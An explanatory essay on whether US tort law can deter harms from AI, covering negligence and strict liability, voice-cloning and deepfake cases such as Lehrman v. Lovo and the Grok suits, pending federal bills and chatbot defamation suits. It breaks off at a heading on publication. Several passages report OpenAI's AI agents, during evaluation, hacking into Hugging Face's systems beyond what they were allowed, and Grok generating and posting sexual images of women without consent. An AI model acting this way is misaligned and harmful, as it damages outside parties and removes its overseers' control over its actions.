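# Whether existing tort law can deter AI impersonation and misconduct by AI agents

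## What tort law is and how it is meant to deter harm

Tort law lets people sue whoever is responsible for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as careless driving that breaks someone's leg or a false story that ruins a reputation. The injured person, rather than a prosecutor, brings the case and can win money or a court order. In the United States, judges have made most of this law, state by state, and legislatures can change it by statute. It applies to AI companies without any special AI legislation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone, including companies that build AI models, has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

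Two recent disputes show the kinds of harm in question. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sold recordings online for $1,200 and $400 to buyers who promised to use them only internally. According to federal judge Oetken's opinion in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), they allege that the buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells text-to-speech software, and that Lovo then offered its subscribers clones of both voices. In the other dispute, OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that AI models it was evaluating had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, which runs a repository of AI technology, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The models were working as AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

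These victims have to sue a person or company behind the software, because the software itself is not a legal person and owns nothing. There are usually up to three possible defendants. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the system, the deployer is the business that uses the system in its own product or operations, and the user is the person who gives it instructions. Lovo, which built the voice software, is a developer, and a subscriber who types a script into it is a user. A publisher that built Lovo's voices into its own audiobook service would be a deployer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both made the models and ran them, so a complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) calls it "both the developer and deployer."

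### What a plaintiff can ask for, and how a case proceeds

The usual remedy is damages, which is money to compensate the victim for losses such as fees, repair bills, wages, and in some cases pain or distress. The other main remedy is an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A voice actor whose voice has been cloned might want both damages for lost work and an order to stop the sale of the clone.

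After the Hugging Face attack, people other than the direct victim sued, primarily for injunctions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, asked a California court to bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. The group's founder hopes that such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's attorney general sued in November for public nuisance, a tort that concerns harm to the public at large. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of gains and fines of $2,500 per violation, none of which would compensate Hugging Face (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). An injunction can change conduct without anyone putting a price on the harm, but the court must then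 decide exactly what the company has to do.

Both kinds of remedy come only after a long procedure. The plaintiff, the party who sues, files a complaint setting out what happened, why the defendant is responsible and what the court should order. According to the guide by U.S. Courts, a defendant in federal court generally has 21 days to answer but can first file a motion to dismiss, which often argues that the complaint states no claim the law recognises. To decide that motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. The judge does not have to accept bare conclusions, such as "the defendant was negligent". California's state courts, where both suits against OpenAI began, call the equivalent request a demurrer.

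If any claim survives, the parties gather evidence in a stage called discovery. They must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer the other side's questions under oath. In a case against an AI company, outsiders may get to see test logs and internal messages about known risks at this stage. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial, on the ground that no material fact is in dispute and the law favours that side. Any remaining claims go to trial, where the plaintiff must show that the defendant is more likely than not responsible. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* calls this standard "preponderance of the evidence", and it is much lower than the criminal standard. The overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, through a ruling or a settlement, and settlement terms often stay private.

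Surviving a motion to dismiss therefore does not establish liability. In July 2025 Judge Oetken dismissed most of the actors' federal trademark and copyright claims but let several claims under New York law go forward, based on facts that he "presumed true". The ruling establishes that New York law offers a remedy if the actors can prove their account. It leaves open whether Lovo's use of the voices was "fully permissioned", as the company had earlier written to the actors' lawyers. The ruling came almost fourteen months after the first complaint, and part of discovery was on hold for about half of that time. Still, such a ruling matters in practice because it opens the company's files to the other side and makes a settlement more attractive.

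### The Hand formula

Courts award damages after an injury, so damages can prevent harm only if companies anticipate them. In theory, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money to avoid it. How much it ought to spend depends on the liability rule.

The ordinary rule is negligence, under which a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known attempt to say what "reasonable" means comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. The crews of two tugs could have kept her afloat had they known that she was leaking, but the attendant had gone ashore the previous evening and nobody was on board to notice. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving her unattended.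 Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, answered that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was crowded and barges were constantly moving. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand did not require someone aboard at all hours, since an attendant "must go ashore at times".

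Suppose, with invented figures, that a company plans a batch of tests on an AI agent. With no precautions there is a 3% chance that the agent breaks into a stranger's computers and does $4 million of damage. Isolating the test machines costs $30,000 and cuts the chance to 1%. That saves two percentage points of $4 million, or $80,000, so a company that skips isolation is negligent. Having staff watch the agent around the clock costs a further $100,000 and cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%. The saving is only $20,000, and reasonable care does not require it. (P here is the reduction in probability that the precaution buys. Hand's shorthand treats the precaution as if it removed the whole risk.)

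| Precautions for one batch | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Isolation | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Isolation and constant watch | $130,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 |

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Juries weigh likelihood, severity and burden roughly, relying on evidence such as industry standards, expert opinion and whether the defendant broke a safety statute. They also judge the defendant's choices long after they were made. The newsletter fathomai gives the example of a juror who must decide whether an AI company chose its safety tests reasonably ten years earlier, in a field that has since moved on. Such a verdict may compensate someone, but other companies can learn little from it about what care requires of them now.

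### Negligence and strict liability as incentives

Under strict liability the defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. In the standard economic model, this rule produces the same level of precaution as negligence. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm. The best level of care, x*, minimises x + p(x)h. At that point, one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. A strictly liable company bears that whole sum, so it chooses x*. A company under the negligence rule owes no damages once it reaches x*, and it would pay more by falling short, so it also chooses x*. In the table, both rules lead to isolation without the constant watch.

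Isolation still leaves $40,000 of expected harm per batch, which falls on strangers under negligence and on the company under strict liability. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains how this difference affects how much of a risky activity people undertake, as distinct from how carefully they do it. Suppose a batch of tests is worth $50,000 to the company before these costs. Under negligence, the company pays $30,000 for isolation, keeps $20,000 and runs the batch. Under strict liability, it faces $70,000 in costs and cancels. In Shavell's analysis, an injurer under negligence carries on until more of the activity brings no further personal benefit, although society would be better off if the injurer stopped once the extra benefit no longer covered the extra accident losses. Similarly, *Sharing Residual Liability* notes that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is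 about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000, however carefully both of them drive.

That seems to favour strict liability for AI agents, since a developer can run a great many of them, each with due care. But this assumes that the company's $50,000 is the whole benefit of the tests. If they also produced safety knowledge worth $100,000 to the public, cancelling them would be a loss to society. Van der Merwe and colleagues object more generally that AI development benefits outsiders as well as endangering them, and that strict liability makes the company pay for the harms without crediting it for the benefits. Strict liability can also make victims less careful. A firm that expects full compensation for any break-in has less reason to secure its own computers, unless the court reduces its award for carelessness, as Hand did with the barge owner.

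Under negligence, a company can reduce its exposure to liability by not investigating or recording what its model might do, because a plaintiff will then find less evidence that it knew of the danger. This weakness may matter more for AI than for barges. Strict liability removes the incentive, because liability no longer depends on whether the company knew of the risk.

American law nevertheless reserves strict liability for exceptional cases, such as abnormally dangerous activities like storing explosives in a populated area. Courts generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, a restriction Shavell objects to in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). Building the most powerful AI models might meet both requirements, since only a handful of companies do it, but judges are reluctant to recognize new exceptions.

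This analysis does not fit the cloned voices very well. Lehrman and Sage allege that their cloned voices were sold deliberately, so nobody needs to work out which precaution would have prevented the sale. To deter such a sale, the law has to make it unprofitable or forbid it.

### Compensation and corrective justice

Deterrence and compensation are two of tort law's several aims, and a policy can achieve one without the other. New Zealand pays most accident victims from a public scheme and bars most lawsuits over the same injuries, which compensates people without using the threat of a lawsuit to encourage care. A fine paid to the state deters harm without compensating the victim. Liability insurance makes it more likely that the victim gets paid, but it can weaken a company's incentive to take care if the premium does not depend on how the company behaves.

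Corrective justice is the moral idea that someone who wrongs another person owes that person repair, even if the payment deters nobody and the victim does not need the money. On this view, a lawsuit can be worth bringing even if it changes no company's behaviour, and a public fund that pays Sage for her voice does not fully correct the wrong, because the money does not come from whoever took it. *Sharing Residual Liability* observes that the economic reading of tort law has become dominant among scholars, and points to the philosopher Jules Coleman for moral alternatives.

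### From harm to payment

Tort law deters a company only if the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the company, sue, prove the case and collect. The company can discount the damages it would owe by the chance that any of these steps fails.

Whether anyone discovers a harm, or AI's part in it, is partly luck. Lehrman and Sage say they learned of the clones by hearing what sounded like Lehrman's voice on a podcast. Stanciuc reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved.

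Victims may be unable to trace who harmed them even when the harm is obvious. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible; five days later OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A less forthcoming developer might have stayed silent. The actors were also lucky, because the podcast's producers confirmed that they had used a paid Lovo subscription.

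The victim must also want to sue and be able to afford it. Asked on CNN about legal action against OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "We don't want to" and explained that his startup of about 200 people had neither the legal resources nor the will (Novak, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, 2026). Hugging Face instead wanted OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power. The obstacle is greater when harm is spread thinly over many people, because no single loss justifies the legal fees. Class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, partly address this problem, and Lehrman and Sage have proposed one for other voice actors.

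The plaintiff must prove that the company's conduct led to the model's behavior and that this behavior caused the injury. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must also show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company failed to take reasonable care. These are technical questions, and the best witnesses may have close ties to the industry. A final judgment can take years, sometimes decades. Most viable claims settle first, which still costs the company money, and van der Merwe and colleagues think the prospect of a long fight and a settlement can itself make companies more careful.

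The last difficulty is collecting damages. A company cannot pay more than it has, so once the damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster does not increase what it stands to lose. An injunction does not depend on the defendant's wealth in this way, but someone still has to notice the harm, trace it to its source and persuade a court to act.

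## Claims over a copied voice, face or body

The tort that best fits a copied voice or face is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It is state law, and Congress has not enacted a general federal version. A victim's chances therefore depend on which state's law applies, and even more on how the copier used the copy. A victim has a strong claim against a company that puts a cloned voice in an advertisement. But the tort mostly does not cover someone who makes a sexual image of an acquaintance and earns nothing from it, so victims in those cases need other laws.

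### What a plaintiff must prove

California has two versions of the right of publicity. Its courts developed one, which applies when someone uses another person's identity to gain an advantage, without consent, and injures that person as a result. A separate statute covers the knowing use of someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising. It sets minimum damages of $750, which helps people who cannot show that they lost money.

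New York's judges never created such a right, so plaintiffs there depend on sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law. As Oetken sets out in the Lovo ruling, they must show that the defendant used their name, portrait, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, and without their written consent. They do not have to be famous. They must sue within one year of the defendant first publishing the material, even if they find out about it much later.

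Ohio and Pennsylvania protect an identity only if it has commercial value. Protection can continue after a person's death, for 70 years in California and 40 in New York.

### Imitations: Midler and White

A cloned voice can imitate a speaker without containing any recording of that person. Human imitators raised the same problem earlier, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, dealt with them in two well-known cases.

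In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When she declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial did not include Midler's name, picture or recording. California's statute did not help her, because it protects a person's actual voice. But the court held that under the judge-made right, an advertiser commits a tort if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

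*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further by letting Vanna White, hostess of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sue over an advertisement that did not show her face. The advertisement, for Samsung video recorders, pictured a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on the show. The court agreed that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the statute, but it let her judge-made claim go ahead because the details together left little doubt about whom Samsung meant. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the court to rehear the case, objected that celebrities could now control anything that reminded the public of them, which would leave less room for parody.

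Under *Midler*, then, an AI company cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that its software generated every sound afresh. The plaintiff must still prove that the voice is widely known and that the company deliberately imitated it. Intent could be hard to prove if the company offers a stock voice that happens to resemble the plaintiff's. David Greene, a former host on the US broadcaster NPR, is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, its AI research tool. In October 2026 a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, so the case continues (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). If Google could show that the voice came from someone who simply sounds like Greene, a claim modelled on *Midler* would be much weaker.

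### Lehrman v. Lovo

Judge Oetken's ruling of July 2025 is the fullest judicial treatment of voice cloning so far. According to the two actors' complaint, the buyer who approached Lehrman said the recordings were for academic research, and the one who approached Sage said they were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lovo named the clones "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and allegedly made Kyle Snow the software's default voice. Lovo also allegedly played Sage's real recording beside her clone in a pitch to investors, and told paying subscribers that they had full commercial rights to whatever they generated.

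The actors brought almost every claim that might fit:

| Claim | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Right of publicity under sections 50 and 51 | Survived |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived |
| Breach of contract | Survived |
| Copyright in Sage's recording, which Lovo played in promotions | Survived |
| Copyright in the recordings used for AI training | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
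| Copyright claims over the clones' new speech | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed |

The trademark claims relied on the Lanham Act, a federal statute that forbids causing confusion about who made or endorsed a product. Judge Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark, as when a celebrity's voice suggests an endorsement. But Lehrman and Sage sell their voices as the service itself. He compared them with Babe Ruth, whose photographs in a baseball calendar showed buyers what the calendar contained, not who had published it. He also worried that the plaintiffs' theory would let Lehrman sue a young actor who happened to sound like him, since the Lanham Act does not require intent to copy.

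Their false advertising claim failed because Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones. Lovo may have been wrong about the rights it could grant, but the Act covers false statements about a product's "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin", which do not include statements about licensing.

Copyright protects a particular recording but not the voice itself. Congress expressly allows people to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, so a clone that speaks new sentences does not infringe, however good it is. Sage could still sue over the clip of her own recording. Lovo had bought the recordings on the marketplace Fiverr, which sold promotional and broadcast rights as extras, and it conceded that it had not bought those rights. The training claim failed because the complaint never explained what training is or how it involves copying. The judge thought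 that gap might be easy to fill.

The right of publicity was a much better fit. Lovo's main argument was that the legislature had left living people unprotected, because its 2021 amendment on digital replicas mentioned only the dead. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already said in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a "portrait", so the legislature had no need to add the living. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". He also found that Lovo could not avoid the claim by giving the voices invented names.

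The one-year deadline was a closer question, because Lovo had published substantial material with the clones more than a year before the actors sued in May 2024. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and the software could keep producing new clips in the actors' voices. Oetken found it plausible that the actors would uncover facts to support this argument. If other courts agree, a company may remain open to suit for as long as it sells a clone, which would make New York's short deadline a much weaker defence.

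The consumer protection claim was based on Lovo's promise to give paying subscribers unrestricted commercial rights. But a subscriber who used the Kyle Snow voice in an advertisement could also be liable to Lehrman under sections 50 and 51. The promise made Lovo's product look better than it was and allegedly drew customers away from the actors, who could sue as Lovo's competitors. The Fiverr chat messages were enough to support the contract claim at this stage, even though Lovo's representatives had used screen names.

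The actors' fraud claim failed because New York lets a fraud victim recover only out-of-pocket losses, and Lovo had paid them the agreed price. A broken promise about future use also normally falls under contract law. The remaining claims failed largely because New York's Civil Rights Law displaces other common-law claims over the use of a person's identity. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Tushnet calls the opinion a "useful map", though she has reservations about some details.

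The case has not settled whether Lovo is liable. The actors filed a new complaint in July 2025, and in September Lovo asked the court to dismiss the revised training claim. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026, but on 27 May Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets and pays its creditors, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the debtor, and Oetken paused the case the next day. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities figure can include little or nothing for the actors' claims. The actors could in principle sue Lovo's subscribers instead, but suing individual podcast and video makers one at a time would rarely be worth the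 legal fees.

### Where publicity claims fail

The most common obstacle is that many states require a commercial purpose. If a man clones his former partner's voice and posts a humiliating recording, he is neither advertising nor trading, so New York's sections 50 and 51 do not apply. California's judge-made right is formally broader, since the defendant's advantage need not be commercial. The victim may have other claims, such as intentional infliction of emotional distress, but that claim requires proof of outrageous conduct and serious distress.

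The First Amendment's protection of speech also limits the right. Newspapers can print a politician's photograph without permission, and film-makers can portray real people. The Supreme Court has decided only one publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), in which a television station broadcast a performer's entire human cannonball act. The Court held that the Constitution did not protect the station. It said much less about works that use somebody's identity to create something new, and lower courts have adopted different tests for them.

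In California, the main question is whether the work transforms the person's likeness into something new. The Ninth Circuit used this test in 2013 when it refused to dismiss a suit by Sam Keller, a former college quarterback whom Electronic Arts had put in a video game. The game showed him realistically, doing what he was known for. By contrast, a California appeals court rejected Olivia de Havilland's claim in 2018 over a television drama in which another actress played her. A realistic digital replica of a singer giving a concert looks closer to Keller's case, while a satirical clip that puts a politician in an absurd situation has a much stronger claim to protection. New York courts reach some of the same results by reading the state's statute to exclude newsworthy uses and matters of public interest. Lovo did not raise a free speech defence, so its case offers little guidance on whether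 that defence would protect a subscriber who uses a cloned voice in a documentary.

People with no public profile cannot rely on *Midler*, and in states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania they must first show that their identity has commercial value. An identity can have commercial value without fame. In 2011 a federal judge allowed Facebook users to sue over advertisements that showed their names and pictures to their friends, because a friend's endorsement is worth something to an advertiser. But a court that sets damages at the price of a licence may award very little for an unknown person's voice, and a company that expects only a small award may treat it as a business expense.

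Finally, the victim may not know whom to sue. Lehrman knew his buyer only as "User25199087" until Lovo's own lawyers identified the account as an employee's. Usually the plaintiff has to sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform to hand over account details, which may lead only to a false name or a foreign address. Victims of voice-clone scams, in which criminals imitate a relative to get money, face the same problem. The difficulty of identifying the user gives plaintiffs a strong reason to sue the company that supplied the software.

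### When the maker of the tool is liable

Lovo was in a weak position on this point because it allegedly obtained the recordings, made the clones, advertised them and sold access itself, without needing any subscriber to supply Lehrman's voice.

Many other cloning services imitate whoever is speaking in a short sample that the user uploads. The user chooses the victim, and the developer may never learn who it is. To win against the developer under sections 50 and 51, the victim would have to argue that a company "uses" a voice for trade when it sells the ability to copy any voice. *Lehrman* does not settle that question. Under the ruling, users can be liable, but that may not help the victim much if the user is anonymous.

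Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which took effect in July 2024, protects simulated voices as well as real ones. Record companies can enforce it on behalf of artists signed exclusively to them. The Act applies to people who knowingly publish an unauthorised voice or likeness, and to anyone who distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce such copies.

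A website that offers unlicensed clones of fifty named country singers would clearly be at risk of liability. A general voice generator probably would not be, even if thousands of its users imitated those same singers, because it also has many lawful uses. Products between these two will be disputed. According to the complaint, Lovo told customers not to imitate celebrities except for personal entertainment, while also boasting of clones made "to near perfection". A court would presumably look at the marketing and at what customers do with the product, because a warning does not establish what the product is primarily for.

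The primary purpose test spares developers of general tools from paying for every misuse, but it also does little to make them careful. A developer clearly outside the Act gains no further legal protection under it by checking that the person whose voice a user uploads has consented. Under the Hand formula, skipping such a cheap check could be negligent if a court first recognised a duty to people users might imitate.

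People are also suing over the use of their voices to build AI systems. Book narrators and others allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI and other voice technology, and in August 2026 both companies were asking federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). If a finished system never sounds like a particular narrator, that narrator's publicity claim must treat the training itself as the use of their identity, whereas Bette Midler sued over a car commercial that imitated her voice.

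### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. When it is sexual, the victim's main loss is rarely a licence fee, and several legislatures have written separate rules. Since 2020, California has let people sue anyone who creates and intentionally discloses a sexually explicit fake of them without their consent, and they do not have to prove a commercial purpose. A 2022 federal statute lets victims sue for $150,000 in damages when someone discloses their private intimate images, but Congress wrote it with real images in mind, and it is uncertain whether it covers fakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not let victims sue.

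The largest group of suits concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her allegations, which are unproven. She says that several accounts asked for sexual images beneath a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab, and that Grok produced pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, including one without her hijab. She also says that when she reported the images, the companies hid them from her but left them visible to other users.

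Her case shows that a narrow definition can easily miss the injury. The federal rules on intimate images cover nudity and sexual conduct, so they may not cover a picture of a woman in a bikini. For Al-Khatahtbeh, the removal of her hijab is a central part of the wrong because she says it targeted her religious identity. Claims for invasion of privacy or emotional distress depend less on how much of the body an image shows.

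The alleged facts also make it harder for xAI to argue that it merely made a tool that others misused. Users typed the requests, but Grok generated the pictures and posted them under the victim's photograph. The companies could have refused the requests or removed the pictures, and they knew about the pictures once she complained. A major dispute will likely be whether they can invoke Section 230, which protects online services from liability for content supplied by others.

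Plaintiffs have tried several theories against xAI. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, argued in a New York suit that Grok was a public nuisance and that, under product liability law, its design was unsafe. xAI sued her in Texas, where its terms of service require users to bring their claims. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a separate class action alleging that the company knowingly lets Grok create sexual images of adults and children without consent and then trains it on the results. If discovery supported that allegation, it would be hard to blame only the users.

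The rulings so far are procedural and don't decide whether xAI is liable. In July 2026 a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI over deepfakes keep their names secret, finding that they reasonably feared threats and retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. That decision may affect how many victims come forward, since suing under her own name can lead more people to look for the images of a woman. In September a California federal judge also refused to pause or move to Texas a proposed class action by women over such images, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

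xAI has meanwhile gone after a user. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Suing users might discourage some of them, but it works only against people whom the company can identify, and it does not require the company to change Grok.

Minnesota has taken the opposite approach by regulating the software. Since 1 August 2026, the state has banned apps and websites that let users generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and the US Justice Department supported xAI. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September, as Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback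 in crusade to take on law* (2026) reported. A fine of that size gives a company a reason to block such requests before anyone complains. The victim does not have to find the user or prove how the image harmed her.

### The NO FAKES and DEFIANCE bills

Two bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. The NO FAKES Act of 2026 (S. 4591) would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). In July it was waiting for a vote of the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*).

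The bill would give people in every state, including those without a strong publicity law, a claim against unauthorised digital replicas. Platforms would have to remove replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts a platform's maximum liability at $750,000 per work. The 2025 version of the bill treated toolmakers much as Tennessee's law does. It covered products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, so it probably would not have covered a general-purpose generator.

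The prospect of large damages could make platforms remove too much, because a platform usually loses very little by wrongly deleting a parody but could be sued for wrongly leaving up a replica. Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Tell Congress* (2026) that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms. A few senators on the committee also raised First Amendment concerns but thought they could resolve them before the full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The objection has some force because, although the 2025 version exempted news, documentaries, satire and parody, a platform deciding thousands of complaints may not check whether each clip is exempt.

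The DEFIANCE Act concerns only sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, and sent it to the House. It would extend the 2022 federal right to sue to clearly cover fakes, with damages of $150,000, or $250,000 where the fake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would not have to show that their image had market value or that the defendant made money. The bill mainly targets people who knowingly make or share the images, so a victim who cannot identify the person behind an account would still need a claim against the platform or the developer.

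## Claims over false statements made by chatbots

Defamation is the tort of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement, called libel when written and slander when spoken. Unlike publicity claims, which concern the copying of a person's identity, defamation claims can arise when a chatbot invents something about a person, such as a criminal record. The plaintiff generally has to show a false statement of fact, publication to a third party, fault and damage. Judges developed these requirements for human authors, and each is harder to apply when no person wrote the words or read them in advance.

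### Walters, Starbuck and Wolf River

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, sued OpenAI in Georgia over a false statement by ChatGPT and lost at summary judgment on 19 May 2025. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. When he gave ChatGPT a link instead, it responded that it could not open documents online. After several more attempts, it produced a summary in which Walters was the foundation's treasurer and was accused of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, worked out within an hour and a half that this was false.

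Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued both Meta and Google. Meta's chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled with him in August 2025. That October he sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including that he had an assault conviction, that someone had accused him of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

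The third plaintiff is LTL LED, a Minnesota solar installer that trades as Wolf River Electric. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The company blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results, and alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation.

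| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google | LTL LED v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the statement | One journalist, who did not believe it | Unidentified users, allegedly millions | Customers, some of whom allegedly cancelled |
| Is the plaintiff a public figure? | Yes | Yes, both sides agree for now | Apparently not |
| Stage | Summary judgment for OpenAI | Motion to dismiss denied | Back in state court, merits undecided |

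The last reported ruling in the Wolf River case concerns only which court should hear it. Google moved the suit to federal court in June 2025, but a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

### Disclaimers and the statement of fact

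Plaintiffs can usually show easily that a chatbot's statement was false, for example when it reported a conviction that does not exist. It is harder to show that readers would take the chatbot's answer as a statement of fact, because the companies warn them it may be wrong.

The Georgia court asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have thought. ChatGPT's replies had included warnings that it could not go online and that its knowledge stopped at a date before the lawsuit began. OpenAI also warned of errors in its terms and other notices. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and he did not believe the answer. The court concluded that the output did not communicate "actual facts" and so could not defame Walters.

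Most of those circumstances were specific to Riehl, but nearly every AI company uses a general disclaimer. If a disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, "this litigation genre is moot", according to a post on Eric Goldman's technology law blog (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). A warning does affect how much readers trust what follows, but a newspaper could not escape libel suits by printing "some of our stories may be wrong" on its front page, and people who pass on a rumour can be liable even if they say they are not sure of it. AI companies also promote their products as sources of information. A general disclaimer therefore seems weak evidence that readers disbelieved a specific, damaging accusation, especially if customers acted on it, as Wolf River alleges.

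Judge Adams did not decide what effect Google's disclaimers had, because Starbuck's complaint did not mention them and the court could not tell which users had seen which warning. Adams added that the test under Delaware law is only whether a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, so Starbuck does not have to prove that anybody believed it.

A federal judge in Illinois ruled similarly in a suit by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google pointed to a warning that AI "may include mistakes", but in September 2026 the judge treated the presence of that warning as a disputed fact and let part of the case continue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Disclaimers have helped one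 company win after discovery, but they did not get either suit against Google dismissed at the start.

### Publication

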